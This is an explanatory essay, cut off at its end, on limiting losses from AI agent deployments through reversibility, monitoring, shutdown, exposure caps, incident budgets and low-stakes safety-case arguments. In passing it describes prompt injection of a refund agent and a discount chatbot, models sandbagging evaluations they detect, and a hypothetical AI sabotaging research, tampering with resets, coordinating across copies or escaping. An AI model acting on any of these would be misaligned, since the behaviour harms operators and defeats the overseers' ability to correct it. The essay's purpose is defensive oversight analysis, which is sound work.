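# Bounding the losses from AI deployment with reversibility, monitoring and withdrawal of access

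## What backstops are and why they are hard to verify

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to take actions itself, such as sending an email, moving money or changing a record. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* points out that this changes the nature of the risk, because the agent's own actions can directly cause a financial loss or break a critical process. Its developer can rarely show that it will never misbehave, since tests cover only some of the situations it will meet. The developer may still be able to make a weaker claim, that people would notice the misbehaviour, stop it and undo it before the losses grew too large. That claim depends on backstops, which are safeguards that limit the harm after an AI system has begun to misbehave. The three considered here are the reversibility of the agent's actions, monitoring, and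 withdrawal of access to the model.

### A night with a refund agent

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers overnight. The agent can issue refunds and edit customer accounts. At 01:00 it starts to go wrong, perhaps because of a bad update or an instruction hidden in a customer's message. It issues about 40 refunds an hour, at $60 each, for goods nobody returned, and replaces the email addresses on some accounts.

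Nothing crashes, and each false refund looks like a normal one. At 02:30 the running total sets off an alarm that wakes the engineer on call. She logs in and has to work out whether she is looking at a fault or a product recall that nobody told her about. If she shuts the agent off, customers will get no answers until morning, and she isn't sure she has the authority to do that. At 03:10 she decides to shut it off anyway. Revoking its credentials takes until 03:30, because a second process has its own copy of the key and keeps issuing refunds from the queue. By then, two and a half hours after the first false refund, the shop has paid out 100 of them, or $6,000.

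The engineer then starts the repair. Some of the refunds have not yet left the payment processor, so the engineer cancels them and recovers the money. The rest have reached customers' bank accounts. The shop can write to those customers and ask for the money back, which balances the books but may confuse them. The engineer can restore the email addresses from a log in minutes. But if a stranger used one of the false addresses to reset a password and read a customer's order history, restoring the address does not undo the disclosure.

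Something similar may have happened in February 2026. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* relays an unverified Reddit post by a small British shop owner, who said a customer had persuaded his chatbot to raise a discount from 25% to 80% on an order of more than £8,000. Vedomosti's *Искусственная помощь* (2026) adds that the bot worked from 18:00 to 09:00, while the owner was off, and had run for half a year without trouble. The owner did not notice the discount until he woke up. When he moved to cancel the order, the customer threatened to take him to court.

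Whether the customer would win is unclear, but the threat is credible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger C$812.02 after its chatbot promised him a retroactive bereavement discount that did not exist, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts. A shop that deletes a promise from its database may still owe what it promised. Businesses do, at least, shut agents off. Mitchell's *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (2026) describes how the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its agent after it wrongly confirmed to a customer that her subscription price would more than double.

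### The terms

*Reversibility* is the degree to which someone can restore the state that existed before an action. The cancelled refunds were fully reversible, but the leak of the order history was irreversible. Asking customers to send money back is *compensation*, a later action that offsets the effect of an earlier one without restoring the earlier state. The distinction matters because compensation usually needs the cooperation of somebody outside the company.

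*Monitoring* means watching what the agent does and flagging what looks harmful. Its *miss rate* is the share of harmful episodes it fails to flag. *Withdrawal of access* means restricting or ending the use of a deployed model, for one shop or for everybody. The *time to stop* runs from the first harmful action until the system can do no more harm, so it includes detection, decision and shutdown. In the shop, those took 90, 40 and 20 minutes, so the shutdown in seconds that a vendor might advertise would have saved less than 20 minutes of the 150.

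All of these need somebody to react. An *exposure cap* does not: it is a limit, enforced outside the model, on the damage the model can do before anyone reacts. If the shop's payment service refused to pay more than $3,000 of the agent's refunds in a night, the false refunds would have ended at 02:15, a quarter of an hour before the alarm. *Token Budgets* (2026) shows what can happen without one. It catalogues 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their spending budgets, and describes how a retry loop costing a few cents per attempt can run to thousands of dollars before an operator notices. (The catalogue collects known failures, so it cannot tell how common they are.)

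A backstop needs to be outside the model because the model itself can be manipulated. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, gives another invented example of a refund agent. In 3 of 20 test scenarios, a planted note induces the agent to attempt a refund above its limit. After the shop adds an independent check on the server, the attack still gets through to the agent, but none of 60 forced attempts ends in a payment. A limit written into the agent's instructions would not have offered this protection, because the agent's reading of its instructions is what failed. A cap also limits only what it counts, so the $3,000 ceiling does nothing about the email addresses.

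A *loss bound* is a stated upper limit on loss, and its two kinds are easily confused. An expected bound limits the average loss. If a night like the one above came once in 200 nights and always cost $6,000, the expected loss would be $30 a night, which many shops would accept. A worst-case bound limits the loss from any single episode. Had the alarm failed and nobody looked until 09:00, the same agent would have had eight hours and paid out $19,200. The worst case falls to $3,000 of refunds if the cap holds, so relying on that figure requires evidence that the cap will hold. Srivastava states as a rule that a favourable expected loss does not replace an assessment of what happens under a severe but plausible scenario.

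An *incident*, as defined in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, is an event that involves the use of an agent and directly or indirectly causes harm. An *incident budget* is the number and severity of incidents a deployment may have in a period before its operator must restrict or stop it. The second term has no settled definition for AI and is an analogy with the error budgets of software operations, which Google's *Embracing Risk* explains with an example. If a team promises that its service will answer 99.999% of queries in a quarter, its error budget is the remaining 0.001%. A fault that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries to fail uses a fifth of that budget. When the budget runs out, the team stops releasing new features until the service is more reliable.

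Writers on AI agents have adopted the idea under several names. *The CASE Framework* (2026) keeps the term "error budget" and reduces the agent's autonomy and adds human review as the budget shrinks. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sets a "failure budget" per 1,000 requests, in which a critical failure counts as 3 and a low-severity one as 0.5. A blog post, *Agent Evals Need Incident Budgets, Not Just Accuracy* (2026), uses the phrase "incident budgets" and sets a separate allowance for each level of severity, with effectively zero for unauthorised irreversible actions. Separate allowances seem to suit the refund agent better, because the weighted count treats six clumsy replies as equal to one critical failure, such as a leaked account, which harms a customer more.

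### Safety cases and where they come from

A *safety case* brings all this together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the shop, the objective might be that the agent never costs more than $3,000 in a night. The argument would explain how the cap and the backstops keep losses within that limit, the evidence would be tests of them, and the scope would name this model with these tools and permissions. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing.

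Safety cases are much older than the AI systems to which developers now apply them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without asking whether its plant was safe. Defence, aerospace and other industries later adopted safety cases. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do, and safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Feakins and colleagues also complain that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment, while older industries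 maintain theirs from design to decommissioning. This complaint is directly relevant to backstops, because they only operate once the system is in use.

### Why backstops resist testing

The shop's agent issues refunds all night, so within a week the shop knows a fair amount about how well it does that. But the shop may have shut the agent down for real only once, or never. A backstop is used only when something else has failed, so the better the agent, the less the shop learns about whether its backstops work. A lack of alarms doesn't show that they work, because a broken check can be as silent as a working check on a healthy system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in an agent system in daily use, reports 67 checks that raised no alarms but had for months been executing empty strings, and so checking nothing.

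Staging the failure, for example by planting false refunds and seeing who notices, is worth doing and would have exposed the 67 empty checks in an afternoon. But the planted fault is one that somebody thought of, and the drill is likely to take place on a weekday, with the person who wrote the alarm in the room and no other emergency to deal with. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists, among the minimum conditions for inferring real-world behavior from a test, that the test inputs represent those of real use. That condition is hard to check for a rare failure nobody has seen yet.

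Backstops are even harder to verify because people are part of the mechanism. On the shop's bad night, one tired person took 40 of the 150 minutes to make up her mind. An engineer who knows she is in a drill decides faster, because she won't lose customers or have to wake her boss. Srivastava would give human oversight no *credit*, meaning no reduction in risk in the safety case, unless somebody has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload. He would also want to know how readily reviewers defer to the machine and whether they have the authority to block what it does. His method is one independent researcher's proposal and nobody has validated it, but it is hard to see what a more lenient standard for human oversight would be.

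The model may also detect the test. Kaur notes that models can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect, and a drill that relies on the agent to misbehave would then measure how it behaves under observation. The shop can partly avoid this by having a script issue the false refunds. This tests the alarm and the engineer well, but it can't establish whether the agent's own misbehaviour would resemble the script's.

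### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the drills go well. The shop plants a burst of false refunds on *n* occasions and monitoring flags every one. Let *p* be the true miss rate. The chance of catching one burst is 1 − *p*, and the chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, such a run would be a surprising piece of luck. So look for the value of *p* at which it would still happen one time in twenty:

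(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *n* independent trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were above 3/*n*, *n* trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/*n*, which would depend on what one believed about the rate before the trials.

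The approximation is a little crude with fewer than about 30 trials. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), for small drug studies in which no patient has had a bad reaction and it is tempting to call the drug harmless. If the shop runs one drill a week, the exact formula gives the following timetable.

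| Drills in a row without a miss | Highest miss rate still compatible (95% confidence) | Time needed at one a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 weeks |
| 29 | 10% | 7 months |
| 299 | 1% | nearly 6 years |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 58 years |

Srivastava's example includes ten successful drills out of ten, and he concludes only that the success rate is at least 69%. (His figure is lower than the 74% that the table implies because he uses a two-sided interval, which puts half of the 5% at each end.) A perfect record in ten drills is therefore compatible with a backstop that fails one in four times it is needed.

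Clean records still have value, as Kaur argues. Kaur calculates that when the failure rate in question is 1%, 520 trials without a failure are stronger evidence than a single observed failure would be. But the same 520 clean trials barely distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. An automated check can support a fairly strict claim because it can run thousands of times overnight. A drill that requires waking an engineer can't be repeated that often, so the safety case should give a coarser number for it.

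All these figures assume that every trial has the same chance of failure and that trials are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the chances in another. These conditions are easy to break. Replaying one burst of refunds 300 times against one fixed rule counts as only one trial. Drills run before a change of model are weak evidence about the chances of failure after it. Results are also dependent when there is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. For example, if the alarm and the shutdown use the same expired credential, both will fail together, even if each worked well when tested alone. And if the model recognises tests, every result depends on the same disposition in the model, so more tests of the same sort add little evidence.

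The count of failures must also be right. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thoroughly investigators looked whenever a report gives zero events. A night without alerts at the shop therefore doesn't count as a successful trial of the monitoring, because the monitoring may have missed an episode. Only episodes that were planted, or that somebody later found by another route, can count toward *n*. If all of the shop's planted episodes are copies of one another, *n* is 1, and one success rules out only miss rates above 95%.

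## Deciding whether a deployment can tolerate errors

A backstop that fails one time in four could still pass ten drills in a row, and few operators will ever run as many as 300. A safety case that relies on backstops therefore has to allow for some bad decisions getting through. Whether that is tolerable depends on the deployment, and is worth settling before anyone tests a backstop. If a few bad decisions could do unacceptable harm, the safety case needs evidence that the agent won't make them. In a *low-stakes deployment*, where a few bad decisions can't do unacceptable harm, the developer can argue from the agent's average behaviour, which is much easier to measure.

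Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, stated this condition mathematically. He works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and he wanted to study how to define a good training objective without also having to prevent rare catastrophes. He therefore assumed a setting in which people care very little about any small number of decisions. He did not propose the condition as a standard for deployments, but it is still a good first test of a real deployment for anyone who knows what it assumes.

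### What the bound promises

The condition uses three quantities. The largest loss a single decision can cause is ρ (the Greek letter rho), measured as if the model behaved well from then on. The delay before retraining is *k* decisions, so what the model learns from decision *t* can first affect decision *t* + *k*. The total number of decisions is *T*. Throughout, the developer keeps training the model on the decisions it makes in use, which is called online training.

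The goal is a total shortfall within O(ρ*k*√*T*) of an aligned model, meaning one of similar ability that does what people intend. The O stands for "at most some constant times". Set the constant to 1, and take an agent that makes a million decisions, none of which can cost more than $10, with a delay of 100 decisions:

ρ*k*√*T* = $10 × 100 × √1,000,000 = $1 million

If every decision were as bad as possible, the loss would be ρ*T*, or $10 million. The bound limits the shortfall to a tenth of that, or $1 per decision. Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the bound per decision falls as the number of decisions grows. After 100 million decisions, the bound is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision.

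The bound is much less useful for short deployments. Dividing it by the ceiling gives *k*/√*T*, which is below 1 only when *T* is greater than *k*². Until then, the bound is no better than assuming the worst outcome for every decision. Doubling *k* doubles the bound and quadruples the value that *T* must exceed.

| Delay *k* (decisions) | Bound after 1 million decisions | Share of the $10 million ceiling | Decisions before the bound is of any use |
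|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 million | 10% | 10,000 |
| 200 | $2 million | 20% | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | $10 million | 100% | 1 million |

Delay may matter less than the table suggests. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026) review known results on learning from late feedback in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*. With a fixed delay, the best achievable shortfall grows with √(*kT*), and the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) derives the same rate. With the constant again set to 1, the shortfall in the example is $100,000, and doubling the delay raises it to about $141,000. Christiano's expression is therefore cautious in the cases the theorems cover. However, the constant is unknown for a real agent, so these dollar figures only show how the loss grows when an input changes, and none of them should go into a safety case.

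The online shop with the refund agent probably doesn't retrain a model. Its nearest equivalent to *k* is the number of refunds the agent can issue before somebody stops it, which was 100 on the bad night. At $60 each, ρ*k* was $6,000. Christiano says ρ*k*, the damage a system can do before it is corrected, must be small compared with everything at stake. But stopping an agent is not the same as correcting it. If the shop restarts the agent with the same fault, the next bad night will cost another $6,000, and the total will grow in proportion to *T*. The shop benefits from the square root only if each failure makes the next one less likely.

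### What the bound assumes

Retraining helps only if the training signal scores decisions correctly. Christiano assumes a perfect objective but concedes that none is available, since the effects of some decisions take years to appear. Suppose the shop retrained its agent to keep refund costs down while staying polite. An agent that politely refused 20 valid $15 refunds a night would score well while costing customers $300 a night, or about $110,000 a year, and more training would teach it to refuse more. When the objective is wrong, the loss per decision doesn't shrink with use, so the √*T* bound no longer holds.

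The theorems also cover only convex losses. A convex loss function is shaped like a bowl, so training that keeps stepping downhill will approach the bottom. The loss functions of neural networks, including language models, are not convex, and training can settle in a hollow partway down. Christiano admits that the bound is hard to prove for them. He expects something similar to hold anyway, because training that can't find the best settings also handicaps the aligned model, and the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He calls this argument heuristic and says he would revise it if experiments contradicted it. A developer who wants to rely on the bound should therefore measure how fast the model adapts, for example by changing its working conditions in a trial and counting the bad decisions it makes before retraining catches up.

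Finally, the formula assumes that no decision can quickly cause irreversible harm. Christiano's examples of such harm are AI systems corrupting their own training process or seizing control of resources. If one decision among the million could cost $50 million, then ρ is $50 million and the formula gives $5 trillion, which is too large to be useful. And if a decision could disable retraining, the delay *k* would have no limit. Developers can do more about this assumption than about the others, because they can remove the actions that would violate it, but they need testing to identify those actions.

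When all these conditions hold, the developer doesn't have to predict every situation the model will meet. If the model behaves badly in a situation that no test covered, the developer can retrain it on the new cases and lose little in making the adjustment.

### A safety case that allows for errors

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) base an entire safety case on the low-stakes condition in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. The paper, written at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, outlines an argument that a developer might one day make. The system is hypothetical, and much of the evidence does not exist yet.

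The system is a slightly superhuman AI that does AI research inside the company that built it. It might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. Because people would struggle to check its work directly, the developer trains it through debate. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is correct, a model that imitates human judgement decides who won, and training rewards the winner. If the debate is well designed, the best strategy is to be honest.

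Buhl and colleagues consider an agent deployed in an offline datacentre. They leave another copy of the system, which only answers questions and cannot run code, to a separate argument. Developers send the agent a research question, and it works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks. It can use the machines in the datacentre however it likes. At the end it sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. During the run, further debates score the agent's actions, and the developers retrain it every *k* steps. They also train a checker model to debate the finished paper several times, and use the paper only if it passes every time.

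The argument that this is safe rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′ (epsilon prime).
3. Online training keeps the error rate in deployment from drifting above a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this deployment.

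All four are open to doubt. For example, nobody knows how to show that a model has not held back during training, and human judges have biases that a debater could exploit. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Even a developer who had proved everything about the error rate would still have to show that the deployment can tolerate the remaining errors. Developers must also show this in any safety case that relies on backstops.

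To be very cautious, Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as if a maximally competent adversary had made it. These are by definition the errors that the training signal fails to catch, so nobody can say what they look like. They might be harmless slips, or a scheming system might have chosen them to fit together. The training signal might also catch the most severe errors and leave only minor ones, which is plausible since people may judge more accurately when a mistake is serious. Buhl and colleagues mention this possibility but don't rely on it.

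Given that assumption, only the number of errors matters. Let *Z* be the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. The agent can affect the outside world only through a false paper, malicious code exported with the results, or escape from the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues analyse only the case of a false paper. They argue that effective sabotage takes at least *Z* bad actions, and that the agent won't manage that many in one run.

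### Why the case turns on *Z*

If a run consists of 10,000 actions and ε is 0.1%, the agent will take 10 bad actions on average. If each action has the same independent chance of being bad, the number of bad actions per run approximately follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of reaching *Z* is easy to calculate.

| Bad actions needed (*Z*) | Chance that one run contains at least that many |
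|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 20 | 0.3% |
| 30 | about 1 in 4 million |

An error rate of 0.1% is too high if five bad actions are enough to cause an unacceptable loss, but more than low enough if it takes 30, even though the agent is the same in both cases. The developer could spend years improving the training and still have no safety case without a good estimate of *Z*, the number of bad actions it takes to cause such a loss.

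The calculation is also sensitive to the error rate, ε. If the true rate is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the chance of reaching 20 bad actions in a run rises from 0.3% to 53%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 consecutive error-free actions. Debate is meant for work that people cannot readily check, so someone would first have to find 3,000 actions that they could check another way.

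The assumption that bad actions are independent is harder to defend. Buhl and colleagues call the step from ε to the number of bad actions straightforward, which is true for scattered slips. But they also assume an adversary, which can choose when to misbehave. Over 100 runs of 10,000 actions each, a rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 bad actions, and the average over all the runs would be the same if they all fell in a single run. The limit therefore has to hold within each run. Online training is supposed to ensure that, but it reacts only after *k* steps. If *k* is 100, an agent could in principle take 100 bad actions before the first correction, more than three times the 30 that looked safe in the table.

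Buhl and colleagues list the definition of an "action" in the datacentre as an open problem. If an action is a single command, a run might contain 10,000 of them, and faking an experiment might take 40. If it is a whole experiment, the run might contain 100, and one fake could be enough. Either definition can work, but ε and *Z* have to use the same one. A developer could make a weak case look strong by measuring the error rate per command but counting sabotage in experiments.

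### How anyone could know *Z*

The proposed evidence for *Z* is threat modelling, in which experts work out how an attack could succeed and what it would need. The safety case needs a lower bound on *Z*, but finding an attack gives only an upper bound. If the experts find a way to sabotage the paper with 12 bad actions, *Z* is at most 12. If they find no attack that takes fewer than 50, they may have missed one, and a superhuman system may well find a shorter route than they did. The checker model helps, because a false paper has to survive repeated debates, but the checker learned from the same kind of training signal as the agent and may share its blind spots.

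*Z* may also change during deployment. Buhl and colleagues point out that online training could make the system more capable, so that it needs fewer actions to do the same damage. *Z* might also be the wrong thing to count if the sabotage consists of statements that are misleading but not false, because the training signal might not score these as errors.

The reset after each run is meant to stop errors from adding up. Without it, an agent that can take only 10 bad actions per run might use five runs to prepare something that needs 50. Buhl and colleagues warn that the system might interfere with the reset. People might also fail to follow the protocol, so they suggest regular outside verification. They add that separate runs might coordinate without communicating, since copies of one model may make the same choice in the same situation. Wiping the machines doesn't change that disposition.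 Nor does it retract a false paper that has already been released, and the harm accumulates if other researchers build on it.

For simpler deployments, *Z* can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Suppose the shop considers losing $6,000 in a night unacceptable, and its payment service refuses any refund above $60. It would then take at least 100 bad refunds to do unacceptable harm, whatever the agent's intentions. This calculation works because the losses add up and something outside the model limits each one. Neither is true of research sabotage, where a single invented data point may achieve nothing for a saboteur or may reverse a paper's conclusion.

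The same shop's agent can also edit customer accounts. If one leaked order history is unacceptable, then *Z* for account edits is 1, and the agent fails the test even though its refunds pass easily. It makes sense to apply the test separately to each kind of action. The shop could let the agent issue refunds under the cap and have a person confirm every change of email address, which would make the deployment low-stakes.

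### Harm from many small steps

Losses can add up to a large total even when the loss from each decision is limited. Christiano raises this objection himself. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days of tiny steps, and argues that AI could still cause enormous trouble there if people couldn't understand what it was doing. The situation would get worse in "a thousand tiny pieces", and nobody would recognise any of them as harmful.

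The bound does take account of small losses, because it limits their sum. What it can't take account of is losses that the training signal doesn't register, like the valid refunds that the shop's agent politely refused. Slow harm is thus mainly a problem with the objective. Buhl and colleagues offer a version of the bound that makes room for it:

O(ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*)

The added term is the cost of the errors that training cannot remove. In the earlier example, with ρ at $10 and a million decisions, an ε′ of 1% adds $100,000 to the original $1 million. After 100 million decisions the two terms are equal, at $10 million each, and beyond that the remaining errors cost more than learning does. With long use, the cost of learning becomes negligible per decision, but a flawed objective still costs 10 cents per decision. An operator who plans to run an agent for years should therefore put more effort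 into finding harms that its metrics miss, such as by auditing a random sample of decisions that nobody complained about. Buhl and colleagues accept that debate over single answers might miss errors that are harmless individually but harmful together, and say they are working on other methods for these.

A deployment is harder to classify when many small steps lead to a sudden catastrophe. The rough personal notes *low vs high stakes alignment* discuss whether the stakes are low if a catastrophe has 100 preconditions, each harmless in itself. Under Christiano's definition of ρ, they seem to be high. He measures the loss from a decision by assuming that the model behaves well afterwards. The first 99 steps therefore cause almost no loss, because a well-behaved model would never take the last one. The hundredth step causes the entire loss, so ρ is the size of the catastrophe.

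On an ordinary day, the refund agent's worst action would lose $60. But if the agent has spent a month collecting permissions that nobody revoked, its next action may be able to do far more damage. An estimate of ρ should therefore start from the most dangerous state the system could reach, or the operator should return the system to a known state often enough that it can't get there. The datacentre reset in the debate sketch does this for the machines.

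Small harms can also add up across deployments. If 1,000 shops use the same model and one bad update costs each of them $6,000 on the same night, the total loss is $6 million, even though each shop may have correctly judged its own deployment to be low-stakes. Only the model's developer can see that total in advance, so the developer has to set *ρk* for all the shops together in its safety case.

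### Failures that allow no second attempt

The low-stakes condition assumes that someone will still be around to retrain the model after a failure. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes this for sufficiently powerful systems. He argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. In his view, they can gather information from weaker systems beforehand, but they can't learn from a failure on that try.

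Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that the first critical try has to succeed. He objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Christiano expects people to learn a great deal from them.

Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, asks what is special about a first critical try. Any failure that must never happen has to be avoided the first time and every time after, which is no cause for alarm in itself. Sipping from a bottle of water, for example, is a critical try at not being poisoned. People have also done difficult things on the first attempt, such as landing on the Moon, usually by practising in safer settings that were similar enough. So the worry must be that safer settings won't be similar enough for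 AI, perhaps because the systems work against attempts to learn about their motives.

He also asks whether the critical moment, which he ties to the point at which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, has to come at all. He argues that the prospects of avoiding it depend on how the systems could do this. People can and should try to ensure that no single system is ever that powerful. It is harder to rule out several systems acting together, because controlling one powerful AI may require others. Systems that seek power independently could also disempower humanity if enough of them tried within a short period. This is easier to prevent when the attempts are further apart, because people may fully recover from one failure before the next begins. They could hardly do that in a few days, but they might in six months. This is the low-stakes argument on a larger scale, and it also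 depends on correction being faster than damage.

Yudkowsky restated his position in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. His main examples come from space flight and war. The Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years. Its engineers had foreseen the need for repairs and built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage its ageing battery, which accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander never received another signal, so the engineers could not correct the mistake.

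Yudkowsky uses the Maginot Line, France's fortifications against Germany, to answer the argument that people will get many small tries. French soldiers could lose many clashes without losing the war, and France had learned from the previous war. But the German army came through the Ardennes forest faster than French planners had thought possible, and France understood its mistake too late to rebuild its defences. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy of composition to conclude that a project allows second attempts because most of its parts do.

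The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, one reader argues that the disagreement must be about how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, a quantitative question that the post can't settle. Another replies that Yudkowsky was always asking whether people learn *enough* before the critical try, not whether they learn anything. Both points seem right. Viking 1 shows that using a correction mechanism can make it fail, but we can't infer from it how often this happens, and the lander had already worked for six years. Having only one attempt also doesn't make failure likely. Another commenter observes that the German plan was a single attempt too, and it succeeded.

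For a developer deciding about a particular deployment, the dispute matters less than the point both sides accept, which is that retraining, monitoring and shutdown can't help after a failure that has removed them. If such a failure is possible, the developer can't use the low-stakes bound. Buhl and colleagues say their own argument works only where it takes many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome, and that this probably won't be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. They still see a use for the argument, because early and carefully confined systems might meet the condition while doing research that makes later ones safer.

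Whether a failure allows another attempt also depends on who bears it. As Yudkowsky notes, losing a space probe can end a manager's career without harming the rest of humanity. The refund agent will never threaten humanity, but a shop with $5,000 in the bank can't survive losing $6,000 in a night, and a customer whose order history has leaked can't make it private again. The developer should ask whether everyone who could suffer a loss could recover from it. The developer should then check whether the agent can reach anything needed to correct the agent itself, such as its logs, the credentials for shutting it down or the data used to retrain it. An agent with write access to any of these could repeat the Viking engineers' mistake during routine work.

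## Testing whether an agent's actions can be undone

Losing $6,000 in a night is less serious if the shop can get most of it back by morning. Reversibility can lower the loss that a deployment has to tolerate, but a developer who wants credit for it has to show that the recovery works. The test has five steps:

1. List every action the agent can take.
2. Class each action by what it would take to undo it.
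3. Rehearse the recovery on a copy of the system while other people's work continues.
4. Measure how long after the action recovery stays possible.
5. Treat any action that nobody has classed and rehearsed as irreversible.

The list of actions to test should come from the agent's permissions, because a misbehaving agent may do things outside its job. If a refund agent's credentials also let it delete accounts, that action belongs on the list. Some tools need several entries. For example, a database tool that can look up one order or erase all of them needs a separate entry for each action.

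### What counts as undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever undoes the change must already have the authority to restore the state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The refund agent's changes to email addresses meet the first two requirements, but a change fails the third if a stranger has already used the false address.

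They sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each. The examples here come from the hypothetical shop.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Act | Looking up an order |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state, with no outsider involved | Act, then notify | Editing an internal note |
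| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Booking a courier that the shop can cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | A refund that has reached the customer's bank |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act alone | Emailing one customer's order history to another |

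The class can depend on timing, because a refund is restorable until it leaves the payment processor and hard to recover afterwards. It can also depend on side effects, because if the shop's software emails customers as soon as the agent issues a refund, an outsider has seen the change within seconds. Waghmare and Sufi ignore such incidental notifications but acknowledge that a reviewer who counts them may choose a more severe class. The cautious choice is to count any notification that promises money, since Air Canada had to honour what its chatbot promised.

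Disclosure is always irreversible in this scheme. Deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it, and a backup of the shop's database doesn't help a customer whose data has leaked. An operator may move other actions to a milder class by saving the earlier state first.

Disclosures are also easy to overlook, because an agent can leak data through an action that looks read-only. For example, it can put a customer's details into the address of a web page it requests. Waghmare and Sufi therefore tested a rule that, once the agent has read data, treats any call able to send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded agent runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have paused the agent for approval at that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires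 approval only before changes. All 11 extra cases depend on treating web requests as a possible leak. Either rule would have interrupted an ordinary run about 1.6 times on average. The replay doesn't show whether the person asked would have refused.

### How far to trust a first classification

Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 in R0. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, they put 115, or 57%, in R4 and classed only 31 as restorable. The share of agents' changes that are irreversible could differ from 57%, because the count doesn't reflect how often agents use each tool and Waghmare and Sufi generally classed a tool by its broadest possible effect.

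Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the draft for 75, were more severe for 67 and were milder for 6. Agreement was lowest for the tools that the draft called restorable. The sample included all 31 of these, and Sufi kept only one in that class. He moved 15 to compensable, 10 to hard to recover and 5 to irreversible.

The check was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and, for 139 of the tools, he approved batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who may carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might notice the change. The two authors therefore don't treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy. But the shop's own staff would have to make assumptions about the same things, and they could easily call an action restorable after thinking only about the data. It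 would be sensible for two people to class the actions separately and to use the more severe class until a rehearsal settles the matter.

The shop also can't simply copy the labels that come with its tools. MCP lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive, but under the protocol's specification, users should not trust these hints unless they trust the source. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints for 481 tools into their own classes, 118 of the results differed from the draft registry, and 33 of those were milder than the registry's. The hints also can't mark an action as compensable.

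An action should default to R4 when nobody knows what it does. Any exception should describe a specific form of the action that somebody has shown to be safe. For example, a rule that allows any database command beginning with SELECT would be too loose. SELECT commands normally just read data, but they can also call functions that change it.

### Rehearsing the recovery

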